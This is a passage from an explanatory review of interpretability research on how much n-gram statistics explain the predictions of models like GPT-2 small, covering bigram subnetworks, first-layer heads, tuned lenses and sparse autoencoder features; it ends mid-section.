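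Word frequency still had some influence on the predictions of fully trained models. Of two words with the same 5-gram probability, the models tended to give the more common one a higher probability, and this tendency was stronger in small models. Michaelov and colleagues describe this as overweighting, but it may partly be good prediction, because many 5-gram probabilities are estimated from only a few occurrences and are therefore unreliable. Interpolation mixes in estimates from shorter contexts for the same reason.

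They also trained a transformer, a modern recurrent network (RWKV) and a state-space model (Mamba) on the same data in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of any two of these models had a correlation of at least 0.93. Training stopped at 4,000 steps, so these results cover only early training. Because three designs with different internal workings made nearly the same predictions and went through the same n-gram stages, a model's resemblance to n-grams reveals little about its internal mechanism.

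### Matching the top guess

Nguyen trained transformers on two datasets, Wikipedia and TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. He then compared the models with n-gram rules one prediction at a time. His smallest model has 160 million parameters and 12 layers, similar to GPT-2 small, but its training data is much narrower.

His 378 rules use up to seven of the most recent tokens, and can leave some out or accept any token in their place. In a story about a character called Roxy who "loved to climb", both the model and one of the rules predicted "play" where the story has "climb". The rule's prediction came from counting what followed the sequence of a full stop, any token, then "loved to" in the training data.

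For every token, Nguyen calculated each rule's prediction and kept the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's, measured by the largest difference on any single token. He then checked whether that rule and the model had the same top guess. The table shows how often they did for the 160M model on TinyStories and a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia.

| Rule | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
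|---|---|---|
| Bigram table | 30.0% | 24.3% |
| Longest match, up to 7 tokens | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Closest unbroken run of up to 7 tokens | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Closest rule that may also leave tokens out | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Closest rule of all 378 | 78.9% | 67.7% |

People usually quote the figures in the last row. A 160M model trained on Wikipedia reached 67.8%, so the Wikipedia result does not depend on the larger model.

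A rule can agree with the model more often than the model is correct, because shared mistakes count as agreement, as with "play" in the story about Roxy. The TinyStories model's top guess was correct 69.6% of the time, and the Wikipedia model's was correct 54.9% of the time.

The bigram table and the longest-match rule can make predictions without access to the model. The last three rows require the model's output first, because Nguyen used it to pick the rule. The closest unbroken run uses the same tables as the longest-match rule, but uses the model's output to choose how many tokens of context to use at each position. This raises agreement by 8.5 percentage points on TinyStories and 8.8 on Wikipedia.

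A larger set of rules also produces more matches automatically. Nguyen points out that with one rule for each token in the vocabulary, each giving its own token a probability of 1, some rule would always match the model's top guess. He therefore also measured how far the whole distributions differ:

$$d(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t |p_t - q_t|$$

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that must move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they give probability to no token in common. Useless rules like the ones above would do badly on this measure whenever the model gives several tokens substantial probability.

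On TinyStories, the average distance was 0.74 with rules that use only one token of context and 0.27 with the full set of rules, so the longer rules capture real structure in the predictions. But the best of 378 rules, picked afterwards, still puts 27% of the probability on the wrong tokens on TinyStories and 39% on Wikipedia.

Nguyen calls his results a description of the model's predictions, not an explanation. Describing a prediction only requires finding a rule that fits it after the fact, but explaining it would also require knowing in advance which rule will fit and why. If a rule that requires "loved to" fits one prediction and a rule that ignores "loved" fits the next, much of what is interesting is why a different rule fits, which the rules don't cover. The 57% and 44% for the longest-match rule come closer to a test of explanation, because that rule's choice doesn't depend on the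 model's output.

Nguyen found that agreement between models partly indicates where the rules fit. He trained five models on TinyStories, each with the data in a different order, and compared their next-token predictions for about 6,000 seven-token contexts. Some n-gram rule usually came close to the models' predictions when the models agreed closely, even if the context was rare in the training data, but the rules tended to fit badly when the models disagreed.

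Models also depart from the counts when they have no further context. Nguyen gave a TinyStories model single tokens with nothing before them, so the best possible predictions were those in the bigram table. The model's predictions were close to the table after common tokens but far off after rare ones. A second model, trained with access to only the current token, came much closer. Normal training rarely requires a model to predict from one token alone, so it does little to improve those predictions.

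### A close match can leave a large loss gap

A high correlation or R² does not imply that n-grams account for most of the loss, as the following invented surprisals show.

| Token | Model (nats) | Bigram table (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Average (loss) | 3.2 | 5.5 |

The two lists of surprisals have a correlation of 0.996, so the bigram surprisals capture 99% of the variance in the model's. But the bigram table's surprisal is 2.0 to 2.6 nats higher than the model's on every token. The averages of the two lists are the losses from the earlier invented example, in which the table's share of the loss explained, measured from unigram, was only 47%.

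The correlation doesn't reflect the gap because its formula subtracts each list's average, which is the loss, before comparing the lists. The regression by Michaelov and colleagues has the same problem because its constant, $b_0$, absorbs any difference in average log-probability. A table that did 2 nats worse than the model on every word could still give an R² of 1.

The error can also go the other way, as in the earlier two-token example, where the losses were equal but the correlation was −1. GPT-2 small's correlation of 0.624 is therefore compatible with a bigram share of about half, which the losses on the Pile suggest, but equally compatible with a quarter or three quarters.

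Agreement on the top guess has a similar weakness, which appears in real models. Nguyen trained three sizes of model on Wikipedia and selected the closest of the 378 rules for each.

| Parameters | Loss on Wikipedia (nats) | Agreement with the closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.63 | 67.8% |
| 420 million | 2.43 | 67.7% |
| 1.4 billion | 2.26 | 67.7% |

The largest model's loss was 0.37 nats lower than the smallest model's, while the agreement stayed within a tenth of a percentage point.

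## Bigram prediction in the first layer

Comparing outputs can't show whether GPT-2 small contains anything like a bigram table. Chang and Bergen looked for one in its weights and found that about 1% of the weights in its layers, together with its embeddings, can reproduce bigram surprisals with a correlation of 0.952. In the models they mapped layer by layer, the first MLP layer holds more of these weights than any other part. Removing the weights ruins the full model's predictions. But neither result measures the share of loss that bigram prediction accounts for, and much of the bigram prediction comes from the trained embeddings.

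### Why the embeddings are not enough

A transformer with no layers can at best approximate a bigram table. Elhage and colleagues write its scores as

$$T = W_U W_E$$

where $W_E$ contains the input vectors and $W_U$ the output vectors. Training pushes these scores towards the logarithms of the bigram probabilities. With GPT-2's vocabulary the match can't be exact, because the two matrices would contain about 77 million numbers between them, far too few to set the scores of 2.5 billion ordered pairs independently.

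GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute output scores, which makes the match to bigram statistics much worse. Without any layers, its scores would be $W_E^\top W_E$, which is symmetric, so "Obama" after "Barack" would get the same score as "Barack" after "Obama". A token's dot product with itself also tends to be large, so the embeddings alone tend to favour repeating the current token.

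Suppose each token had a vector of two numbers instead of 768, with "Barack" at (3, 1) and "Obama" at (1, 3). After "Barack", the score for "Barack" is 3×3 + 1×1 = 10 and the score for "Obama" is 3×1 + 1×3 = 6. If these were the only two candidates, softmax would give a second "Barack" a probability of 98%.

A layer can fix this by turning the vector before the final comparison. A quarter turn takes "Barack" from (3, 1) to (−1, 3), so "Obama" scores 8 and "Barack" scores 0. The same turn takes "Obama" to (−3, 1), which gives "Barack" a score of −8, so the order of the two words now matters. Since a layer can only add to the residual stream, it has to add (−4, 2) to get from (3, 1) to (−1, 3). This cancels the current token's vector and adds a new one. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some neurons and attention heads in transformers do this kind of cancelling, by reading information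 from the stream and adding back its negative.

The change has to happen somewhere in the layers. An MLP is well suited to it because its nonlinear function can change different tokens' vectors in different ways. An attention head could also contribute by attending to the current position and transforming the vector there.

Layer normalisation slightly extends what the embeddings can represent. Just before the final comparison, it rescales the vector and adds a fixed bias. The dot product of that bias with each token's embedding is the same whatever the current token is, so the bias can raise the scores of common tokens everywhere. Even with no layers, GPT-2 small's embeddings could therefore represent overall token frequency quite well, though ordered pairs of tokens are harder for them to represent.

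Studies of real embeddings suggest that they are badly arranged for predicting what comes next. In *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, Bertolotti and Cazzola find that input embeddings tend to be similar for words with similar meanings, and output embeddings for words that appear in similar contexts. Neither arrangement puts a word close to the words that follow it. The blog post *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* finds the usual word-embedding analogies in GPT-2 small, such as "king" being to "queen" roughly as "man" is to "woman", although they are not very reliable.

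A shared matrix also seems to suit the model's output better than its input. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, one with a shared matrix and one with separate input and output matrices. After a linear transformation to align the matrices, the shared vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the separate output vectors and 0.53 with the separate input vectors, where 1 means two vectors point the same way.

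Lopardo and colleagues trace this to early training, when the matrix gets much larger updates from the output end than from the input end. Strengthening the input updates reduced the bias. The two OLMo versions had somewhat different training data, but comparing GPT-Neo 2.7B, which uses a shared matrix, with Pythia 2.8B, which uses separate ones, gave the same ordering. They didn't test GPT-2. If the result holds for GPT-2 small, its first layer starts from a vector that mostly encodes how to predict the current token, and has to turn it into one that predicts the next.

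### Searching for the smallest bigram predictor

Chang and Bergen left the model's weights unchanged and trained a mask, which multiplies each weight by a number between 0 and 1. They wanted a mask that keeps as few weights as possible and still makes the model predict like a bigram table.

Keeping or dropping a weight is a yes-or-no choice, but the usual training methods need quantities that can change gradually. Their method, continuous sparsification, gives each weight a trainable number $m$ and calculates its mask value as sigmoid($m/T$), where $T$ is a temperature. The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. All the mask values start at 0.5. The temperature falls at every step, by a total factor of 150 to 22,000 over a run of 5,000 to 10,000 steps, and the S becomes almost a vertical jump. A weight with $m$ = 0.1 has a mask value of 0.52 at the initial temperature and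 practically 1 at the final one. When hardly any mask values are left between 0 and 1, the researchers round them all to one or the other.

The mask's training minimises

$$\mathrm{Loss}(M,x)=\mathrm{CrossEntropy}\big(P(x),\mathrm{MaskedModel}_M(x)\big)+\lambda\,\frac{\lVert M\rVert_1}{|M|}$$

The first term compares the masked model's probabilities with the bigram probabilities $P$. In the toy corpus about the cat and the mat, the bigram table gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 after "the", and "mat" and "fish" 0.25 each. The masked model does best on this term by giving exactly those probabilities after every "the", regardless of the earlier text.

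The second term is a penalty $\lambda$ times the average mask value, which ends up as the fraction of weights kept. With $\lambda$ = 10, keeping another 1% of the weights is worthwhile only if it reduces the cross-entropy by at least 0.1 nats. With no penalty, most searches kept about half of the weights, but these may not all have been needed, because without a penalty there is no reason to drop a weight that has no effect.

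Chang and Bergen tried eight penalties from 0 to 1,000 on each model. The best subnetwork for GPT-2 small reached a correlation of 0.979 with bigram surprisals, compared with 0.624 for the whole model. For closer study, they picked the sparsest subnetwork whose correlation was within 0.04 of the correlation reached without a penalty.

| Model | Weights kept | Share of the layers' weights | Correlation with bigrams | Best at any size |
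|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 904,866 | 1.07% | 0.952 | 0.979 |
| GPT-2 small replication | 924,639 | 1.09% | 0.962 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 large | 727,556 | 0.10% | 0.946 | 0.986 |
| Pythia 160M | 7,238,986 | 8.52% | 0.953 | 0.964 |
| Pythia 1B | 1,378,087 | 0.17% | 0.959 | 0.987 |

Larger models do not seem to need larger bigram predictors. GPT-2 large has eight times as many weights in its layers as GPT-2 small, but its sparse subnetwork is smaller. In all the models, the correlation stopped improving at roughly 10 million weights. Pythia 160M is an outlier in the table. Its layers are the same size as those of GPT-2 small, but it needed eight times as many weights to reach the same correlation.

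The 1.07% for GPT-2 small is a share of the 84,934,656 weights in the layers, because the mask covers only those. The search left the embedding matrix intact, and its 38.6 million numbers bring the working network to about 39.5 million parameters, or 32% of the whole model. The subnetwork has only 18 weights in the layers for each token in the vocabulary, compared with 768 numbers per token in the embedding matrix. Most of the predictor's information about individual tokens must therefore be in the embeddings, with the layer weights supplying a transformation that all tokens share.

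### The first MLP layer and the turn towards the next token

Chang and Bergen mapped the subnetworks by layer in Pythia 1B, Pythia 160M and the GPT-2 small replication. In all three, the first MLP layer contains more of the subnetwork's weights than any other attention or MLP layer at every stage of training. But as training continues, the subnetworks spread to later layers and into the attention heads.

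In the fully trained Pythia 1B, 82.1% of the subnetwork's weights are in MLP layers and 17.9% are in attention heads. Of that 17.9%, 11.6 percentage points are in the weights that determine what information a head carries over, and 6.3 are in those that determine which positions it attends to. This fits bigram prediction, which doesn't need earlier positions but might use a head to transform the current token's vector.

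The same concentration in the first MLP layer appears in untrained models with random weights, so location alone is poor evidence that training stored bigram knowledge there. Chang and Bergen suggest that the architecture itself creates a bias toward the first layer, possibly because earlier layers receive larger updates. The mask search would have the same bias, because it adjusts the mask values using the same kind of updates as ordinary training.

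The subnetworks do change with training, however. Their correlation with bigrams peaks after the full models' outputs have begun to diverge from bigrams, by more than 1,000 steps in the replication and Pythia 160M and by more than 2,000 steps in Pythia 1B. So a model's predictions can become less bigram-like while a bigram predictor inside it is still improving.

After that peak, a subnetwork needs more weights to do equally well. In Pythia 1B, 500,000 weights reach an estimated correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at step 143,000, the end of training. Chang and Bergen propose that training partly reuses the bigram weights for more refined predictions, which makes the plain bigram predictions harder to extract.

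To see what the first layer does to the residual stream, they recorded the stream's vectors for 128,000 tokens. For each layer, they fitted one linear map from the stream back to the token's input embedding and another forward to the final vector, which the model uses to compute its prediction. A linear map generally stretches some directions and turns others. They ignored the stretching, calculated the turning angles from the map's eigenvalues, and took the median. The quarter turn in the "Barack" example would count as 90 degrees, and a map that only stretches as 0.

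The first of GPT-2 large's 36 layers turns the vector 56.2 degrees away from the input embedding. This reduces its angle to the final vector from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees, or by about a third. The full GPT-2 small replication shows the same sharp turn at the first layer.

The bigram subnetworks reproduce this turn. In the first layer of Pythia 160M's subnetwork, the angle back to the input rises from 0 to 47.0 degrees and the angle forward falls from 68.5 to 34.5. Random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each part of the model turn much less. A model that shares one matrix between input and output needs this turn, but it also occurs in Pythia, which has separate matrices.

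### What breaks without the bigram weights

A mask search might build a bigram predictor from weights that the full model uses for something else. To check this, Chang and Bergen ran the search again, training the mask to match the full model's own predictions instead of bigram probabilities. They call the results optimal subnetworks because this method prunes a model with as little harm as possible.

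When the penalty was high enough to leave very few weights, the optimal subnetworks' surprisals correlated better with the bigram table than with the original model. The search therefore arrived at something close to bigram prediction without having it as a target. This result bears more directly on loss than any other in the paper. It suggests that bigram prediction is about the best use of a model's weights if it can keep only a few.

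The two searches also picked some of the same weights. In Pythia 1B, the optimal subnetwork contains 38.0% of the bigram subnetwork, 15.3 times as much as expected by chance. In GPT-2 small, the overlap is 14.3%, or 7.3 times chance. That is far too large to be an accident, but about 86% of GPT-2 small's bigram weights are still missing from an optimal subnetwork that is slightly larger than the bigram one. GPT-2 small probably contains many sets of weights that could produce rough bigram predictions, and Chang and Bergen don't claim that their subnetworks are the only ones.

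They also compared the two kinds of subnetwork by ablation, measuring the loss on 1.2 million tokens of web text. Removing a bigram subnetwork raised the loss about as much as removing a slightly larger optimal one, and sometimes more. GPT-2 large without its bigram weights continued "This is a sentence that" with repeated line breaks. The bigram weights on their own produced locally plausible nonsense, including "the best way to be the best to the same time".

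A model that lacked only bigram knowledge would still have its grammar, its longer phrases and its ability to copy, so it should be able to write more than line breaks. Chang and Bergen's definition of a necessary circuit describes the ideal case, in which removing the circuit takes away only its own contribution to the model's behaviour. Here the removal left almost nothing useful, so the other parts of the model evidently depend on these weights too, perhaps because later layers can use a token's vector only after the first layer has transformed it.

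A simpler experiment on a larger model also shows how much depends on the first layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, deleted the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time, passing the residual stream past the missing layer. Deleting the first layer drastically increased the loss, while deleting any other barely changed it. Damage to the first layer therefore raises the loss more than damage to other layers, whether or not the damaged weights are involved in bigram prediction.

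Chang and Bergen also removed random subnetworks, which did almost no harm. This comparison controls for the location of the weights but not for their size or influence. A mask search probably selects influential weights whatever its target, and removing those would do more harm than removing average ones. The ablation therefore shows convincingly that the bigram weights matter, but it doesn't show that they matter because they predict bigrams.

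### How much the trained embeddings do by themselves

In an appendix, Chang and Bergen tested how much of a model they could replace with something simpler, and their results are the most important caution. The table gives the correlation with bigram surprisals in each case. None of these searches used a sparsity penalty.

| What makes the prediction | GPT-2 small replication | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B |
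|---|---|---|---|
| Trained embeddings with nothing in between | 0.680 | 0.305 | 0.628 |
| Trained embeddings with a fitted linear map in between | 0.921 | 0.615 | 0.936 |
| Subnetwork of a completely untrained model | 0.759 | 0.787 | 0.896 |
| Subnetwork of untrained layers with trained embeddings | 0.974 | 0.965 | 0.986 |
| Subnetwork of the fully trained model | 0.987 | 0.964 | 0.987 |

The replication's embeddings alone have a correlation of 0.680, the same to three decimal places as the entire replication, although they surely predict text much less well. Much of this correlation probably comes from overall token frequency, which the embeddings can represent without distinguishing "Barack Obama" from "Obama Barack".

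A linear map between the embeddings raises the figure to 0.921. With a matrix $A$ in the middle, the score for token $b$ after token $a$ becomes $e_b^\top A\,e_a$, where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are their embeddings. Unless $A$ is symmetric, this score can differ from the score for $a$ after $b$. The quarter turn in the "Barack" example is such a matrix. A single 768 × 768 matrix could therefore do most of what the first layer appears to do in the bigram subnetwork, and the MLP's nonlinear function contributes only the rest.

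The result for untrained layers is harder to reconcile with the idea that the trained layers store bigram knowledge. If the layers' weights are random but the embeddings are trained, a mask can still produce a correlation of 0.974. Full training raises that to 0.987, which cuts the variance that the subnetwork fails to capture from 5.1% to 2.6%. Even when everything is random, including the embeddings, the search reaches 0.759. The mask itself can hold a lot of information, because it involves a yes-or-no choice for each of 85 million weights.

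So a good bigram subnetwork is not strong evidence about what training put into the layers. The sparse subnetworks are better evidence, because there are far fewer ways to choose 1% of the weights than half of them. The table doesn't show whether untrained layers with trained embeddings would also yield a good predictor at 1%, which would settle this.

Chang and Bergen accept that their search alone might be too powerful a test, so they rely on the ablations, the overlap with optimal subnetworks and the turn in the first layer to show that the subnetworks aren't arbitrary. They also say they aren't claiming that the full model makes bigram predictions in its early layers and refines them later. When a mask sets 99% of the weights to zero, the remaining weights operate on a very different residual stream from the one in the intact model, so they can produce bigram predictions there even if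 they never do so in normal use.

### Reading predictions from early layers

The direct way to look for an early bigram prediction is to stop the intact model partway and see what it would predict. The simplest version is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 using GPT-2. It applies the model's normal last step to the residual stream after an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

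Here $h_\ell$ is the stream's vector after layer $\ell$, and $W_U$ is again the matrix of output vectors. Nostalgebraist found that GPT-2's predictions approach the final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer.

The logit lens is too weak for early layers because it finds a prediction only if the stream already has the form that the last step expects. In the "Barack" example, a quarter turn would make the vector (3, 1) predict "Obama", but the logit lens would show "Barack". It would also miss a bigram prediction in any other form that the last step doesn't expect.

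Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found these failures in other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often the current token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, its probabilities were systematically too high for some tokens and too low for others until the very end of the network.

Their alternative, the tuned lens, adds a linear transformation for each layer:

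$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

The tuned lens uses a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, trained to make its output as close as possible to the model's final probabilities while the model stays unchanged. It predicted text much better than the logit lens at every depth and was far less biased. Its predictions generally improved from one layer to the next.

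The tuned lens may be too strong for testing bigram prediction, though. Chang and Bergen's linear map is essentially a tuned lens placed before the first layer, and it reached 0.921 in the GPT-2 small replication. No layer had processed the token at that point, so the map must have computed the prediction itself. Any bigram predictions a tuned lens finds after the first layer could likewise come from the lens.

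Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues tested whether their lens uses the same information as the model. They found the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens's output, then removed each one and measured how much the model's own output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, the same intervention shifted the lens's and the model's predictions more similarly in later layers than in early ones. The lens is therefore least trustworthy in the layers where the bigram subnetworks are concentrated.

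A list of losses after each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers would still be useful. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues plot perplexity by layer for the GPT-2 models, measured on the Pile, but don't give the values. The most informative number would be the difference in loss between a tuned lens applied before the first layer and one applied after it. This would measure what the layer adds to the information a linear map can already extract from the embedding.

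Lopardo and colleagues give the starting point of such a list for OLMo-1B, although they measure the distance from the model's final predictions, not the loss on real text. Before the first layer, the tuned lens was about 6.4 nats away in the version with a shared matrix and 4.9 in the one with separate matrices. The gap narrowed gradually over the layers. They take this as a sign that a shared matrix makes the early layers less effective. Chang and Bergen's correlations don't show this disadvantage, since the linear map worked much better in the GPT-2 small replication, which shares its matrix, than in Pythia 160M, which doesn't.

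### From a subnetwork to a share of the loss

Putting GPT-2 small's bigram subnetwork into the share formula requires its loss on ordinary text, which Chang and Bergen came very close to measuring. Their search directly minimised the first term of their training objective, which equals the loss for a predictor that uses only the current token, provided that the bigram probabilities come from the same text. The subnetwork's loss is therefore probably not far above the bigram table's. But they report only correlations, which don't determine the average surprisal.

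No predictor that uses only the current token can have a lower average loss than a bigram table counted on the same text, so the subnetwork's share can't be meaningfully higher than the table's. The table accounts for about half of GPT-2 small's improvement over unigram frequencies, if the rough estimate from the Pile is right. A tighter figure would require measuring the average surprisal of the 904,866-weight subnetwork, a unigram table, and the full model on the same stretch of OpenWebText.

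## Longer token patterns in the early layers

GPT-2 small needs attention heads to bring in earlier tokens before it can use patterns longer than bigrams. Several heads in its first layer do this in a way that suits split words and short phrases, but half of the heads in that layer gather a rough summary of the last 50 or so tokens, which no n-gram table contains. Most of the evidence is examples of what particular heads and neurons respond to. The few studies with a loss figure measured how much removing or replacing something raised the loss, so none gives the share of GPT-2 small's loss that longer n-grams explain.

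### How two tokens become one pattern

GPT-2's tokeniser splits " sapiens" into " sap" and "iens", and "Aliens" into "Al" and "iens". At "iens", a bigram table can't tell the two words apart, so it predicts a mixture of what follows both. A transformer can separate them in three steps, shown here with invented numbers and without layer normalisation:

1. At "iens", an attention head attends to the token before it and adds information about that token to the residual stream. The vector at "iens" now encodes both tokens.
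2. An MLP neuron receives 1 if the current token is "iens" and 1 if the previous token is " sap", and its bias subtracts 1.5. Any negative total becomes zero. In "Aliens" the total is 1 − 1.5, so the neuron stays off. In " sapiens" it is 2 − 1.5, so the neuron has an activation of 0.5.
3. The neuron multiplies its output vector by 0.5 and adds it to the stream. If that vector has a dot product of 4 with the embedding of " evolved", the score for " evolved" rises by 2. Its odds against any token with an unchanged score rise by a factor of e², or 7.4.

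This trigram prediction depends on the cut-off at zero. Without the cut-off, " sap" would raise the score of " evolved" by the same amount whatever token came after " sap". GPT-2 small uses a smoother cut-off, so its neurons don't switch off as sharply. The head can also do some of the selecting, since the current token affects how strongly the head attends to " sap".

After the first layer, each position can hold information about two tokens, so a second-layer head that attends to the previous position can add information about a third. Heads that attend to several recent tokens at once can cover a longer phrase in fewer layers.

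### N-gram neurons in OPT

The clearest examples of neurons that detect particular tokens come from Meta's OPT models. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded which neurons activated in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They began with neurons for which five tokens or fewer covered at least 95% of activations. Of those tokens, they kept the ones that activated the neuron at least 95% of the times they appeared. If the remaining tokens still accounted for 95% of the neuron's activations, they called it a token detector. Whether such a neuron activates depends almost entirely on the current token rather than the earlier text.

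The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors, most of which respond to variants of a single word. One responds to "weather" with or without a capital letter or leading space. It raises the scores of " patterns" and " conditions" and lowers those of "weather" and its variants. More than 80% of the detectors push the residual stream away from the tokens that activate them, so they help bigram prediction both by cancelling the current token and by promoting the next.

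Voita and colleagues found similar neurons for sequences of two and three tokens. Larger models generally had more specialised neurons, and the gap between large and small models was wider for these longer sequences, so the 66-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to GPT-2 small. A model with fewer neurons can't dedicate as many to individual phrases, and may have to represent each phrase with several neurons that also have other functions. The OPT study also reports no loss figure, so it doesn't show how much the detectors improve prediction, even in the largest model.

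### Split words in GPT-2 small's first layer

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for the assembly of split words directly in GPT-2 small's weights. The score that decides how strongly a first-layer head attends from position $i$ to an earlier position $j$ is

$$s_{ij}=x_iWx_j^\top+b\,x_j^\top,\qquad x_i=\frac{e_i+p_i}{\sigma_i}$$

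Here $e_i$ is the token's embedding, $p_i$ is the position vector, and $\sigma_i$ is the rescaling from layer normalisation. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ come from the head's weights. Multiplying out the sums gives six terms. One of them, $e_iWe_j^\top/(\sigma_i\sigma_j)$, compares the two tokens, so it shows which earlier tokens the head attends to most from the current token, regardless of their positions. Two others depend almost entirely on position and show which distances the head attends to most.

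When the current token is "iens", " sap" has the highest token score of any token in the vocabulary in heads 4 and 7 (counting from 0), and "Al" has the second highest in head 7. For "tarian", "Liber" has the highest score in head 4. For " Jackson", head 7 gives high scores to " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". The position terms give higher scores to nearby tokens, and when Kamoda and colleagues ran the model on OpenWebText, head 7 did attend mostly to the nearest tokens.

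They also tested whether these examples were typical by comparing each head's token scores with bigram counts from OpenWebText. Their measure, AUROC, is 1 if a head ranks the tokens that often precede the current one above all others, and about 0.5 if it ranks tokens at random. The table combines their results with a separate, informal analysis that sorted the heads by how their attention depends on distance.

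| First-layer heads | Where they mostly attend | AUROC against bigram counts, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | The last five tokens or so | 0.63, 0.69, 0.88 |
| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Spread over the last 50 tokens or so | 0.73, 0.55, 0.79, 0.44, 0.40, 0.62 |
| 1, 5 | Earlier copies of the current token | 0.40, 0.29 |
| 11 | Unclear | 0.81 |

Head 7 fits the account of split words best on both measures. Heads 6 and 11 are outside the short-range group, but they match bigram counts better than heads 3 and 4 do. The AUROC ignores distance, so a head that attends to related words anywhere in the recent text could also score well. According to another informal study of the weights, head 6 helps complete foreign names and code.

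Any single label for a head is approximate. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% of them have several unrelated roles (*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024).

The weights show that "iens" attends to " sap", but they don't show how much this improves the next prediction. Kamoda and colleagues also note that something should turn this kind of attention off when a token is already a whole word, since it has no other parts to attend to, but they don't identify what does this.

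### A bag of recent tokens

The six heads with longer reach do something that an n-gram table can't. Their attention to a token falls off exponentially with distance over about 50 tokens, and it depends only weakly on the current token. Their combined output at position $n$ is roughly

$$\sum_{j\le n}a_j\,v(t_j)$$

where $a_j$ is the weight for that distance and $v(t_j)$ is a fixed vector for the token at position $j$. This is close to a "bag of tokens", a summary that records which tokens appeared but almost nothing about their order.

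A bag of recent tokens is good for identifying the language, topic or style of a text. For example, the word "no" is common in both English and Spanish, but English text might continue with "longer" and Spanish text with "es". A bigram table counted on both languages mixes these continuations, while a model that also uses a bag of recent tokens can separate them by language.

Some neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the bag in this way. One separates British from American text, and another responds to religious writing. Each recent token raises or lowers the neuron's input by an amount that is fixed for that token and shrinks with distance. The analysis that identified these heads used this approximation to predict when the neurons would fire. The predictions were usually right about whether a neuron was on or off, but typically missed the exact value by about 0.5. The approximation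 also assumes that the current token is always "the", which is a considerable simplification.

This work has no loss figure either. But short n-grams and copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token don't explain any reduction in loss that GPT-2 small gets from recognising Spanish or religious writing. The bag begins in the first layer, where the evidence for bigrams and split words is also strongest.

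### Sparse autoencoder features and token lookup

Individual neurons and heads often have several roles, so many researchers analyze models with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of studying those parts directly. An SAE is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call each direction a feature and interpret it by looking at the text that activates it.

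Kissane and colleagues trained an SAE on the attention output of each layer in GPT-2 small and inspected the ten features most closely tied to each head. In the first four layers, they found mainly features for single tokens and bigrams and, to a lesser extent, features for specific verbs and fragments of names. Some features in these layers also tracked the wider context.

They measured the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real attention output:

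$$\text{loss recovered}=1-\frac{L_{\text{SAE}}-L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with that layer's attention output set to zero. The SAE recovered 99% in the first layer with an average of three active features per position, but only 78% in the second layer with 20. A few features per position are therefore enough to describe the first layer's attention output, as we would expect if the layer were doing token lookup. But those features don't have to be n-grams. One could, for example, represent religious writing.

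The 99% is also measured against a harsh baseline, the loss when the output is set to zero. If zeroing the output raised the loss by 5 nats (an invented number), an SAE that recovered 99% of that increase would still add 0.05 nats. Loss recovered measures the quality of the SAE's reconstruction, and its baseline differs from the one used for the share of loss explained.

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) tested token lookup more directly. They examined RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small's residual stream, and estimated that 35% to 45% of its features reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common bigrams. At layer 8, past the middle of the model, 76% of the features responded to some token on its own. A minority responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these features tended to have more interesting meanings.

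It would be a mistake to conclude that 70% of GPT-2 small's computation is bigram lookup. Dooms and Wilhelm blame much of the result on how SAEs learn. Some short sequences appear millions of times more often than others in OpenWebText, so an SAE can reduce its average error most by reserving features for the common ones. Their remedy is to give the SAE a lookup table with one vector per token:

$$\hat a_t=W_{\text{dec}}f(a_t)+b_{\text{dec}}+W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

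Here $a_t$ is the model's vector at token $t$ and $\hat a_t$ is the reconstruction. The first two terms are an ordinary SAE, with $f(a_t)$ as the feature activations. The last term supplies a standard vector for the current token, so the features only have to account for what the context changes.

At layer 8, this design reconstructed GPT-2 small's vectors equally well with about 25% fewer active features, and fewer than 5% of its features responded to any single token. GPT-2 small was the same in both cases, so the share of features that reduce to tokens depends heavily on the SAE's design.

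The loss figures come from Pythia 1.4B, a larger model than GPT-2 small. The table shows how much the loss rose, as a percentage of the model's normal loss, when each SAE's reconstruction replaced the real vectors. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

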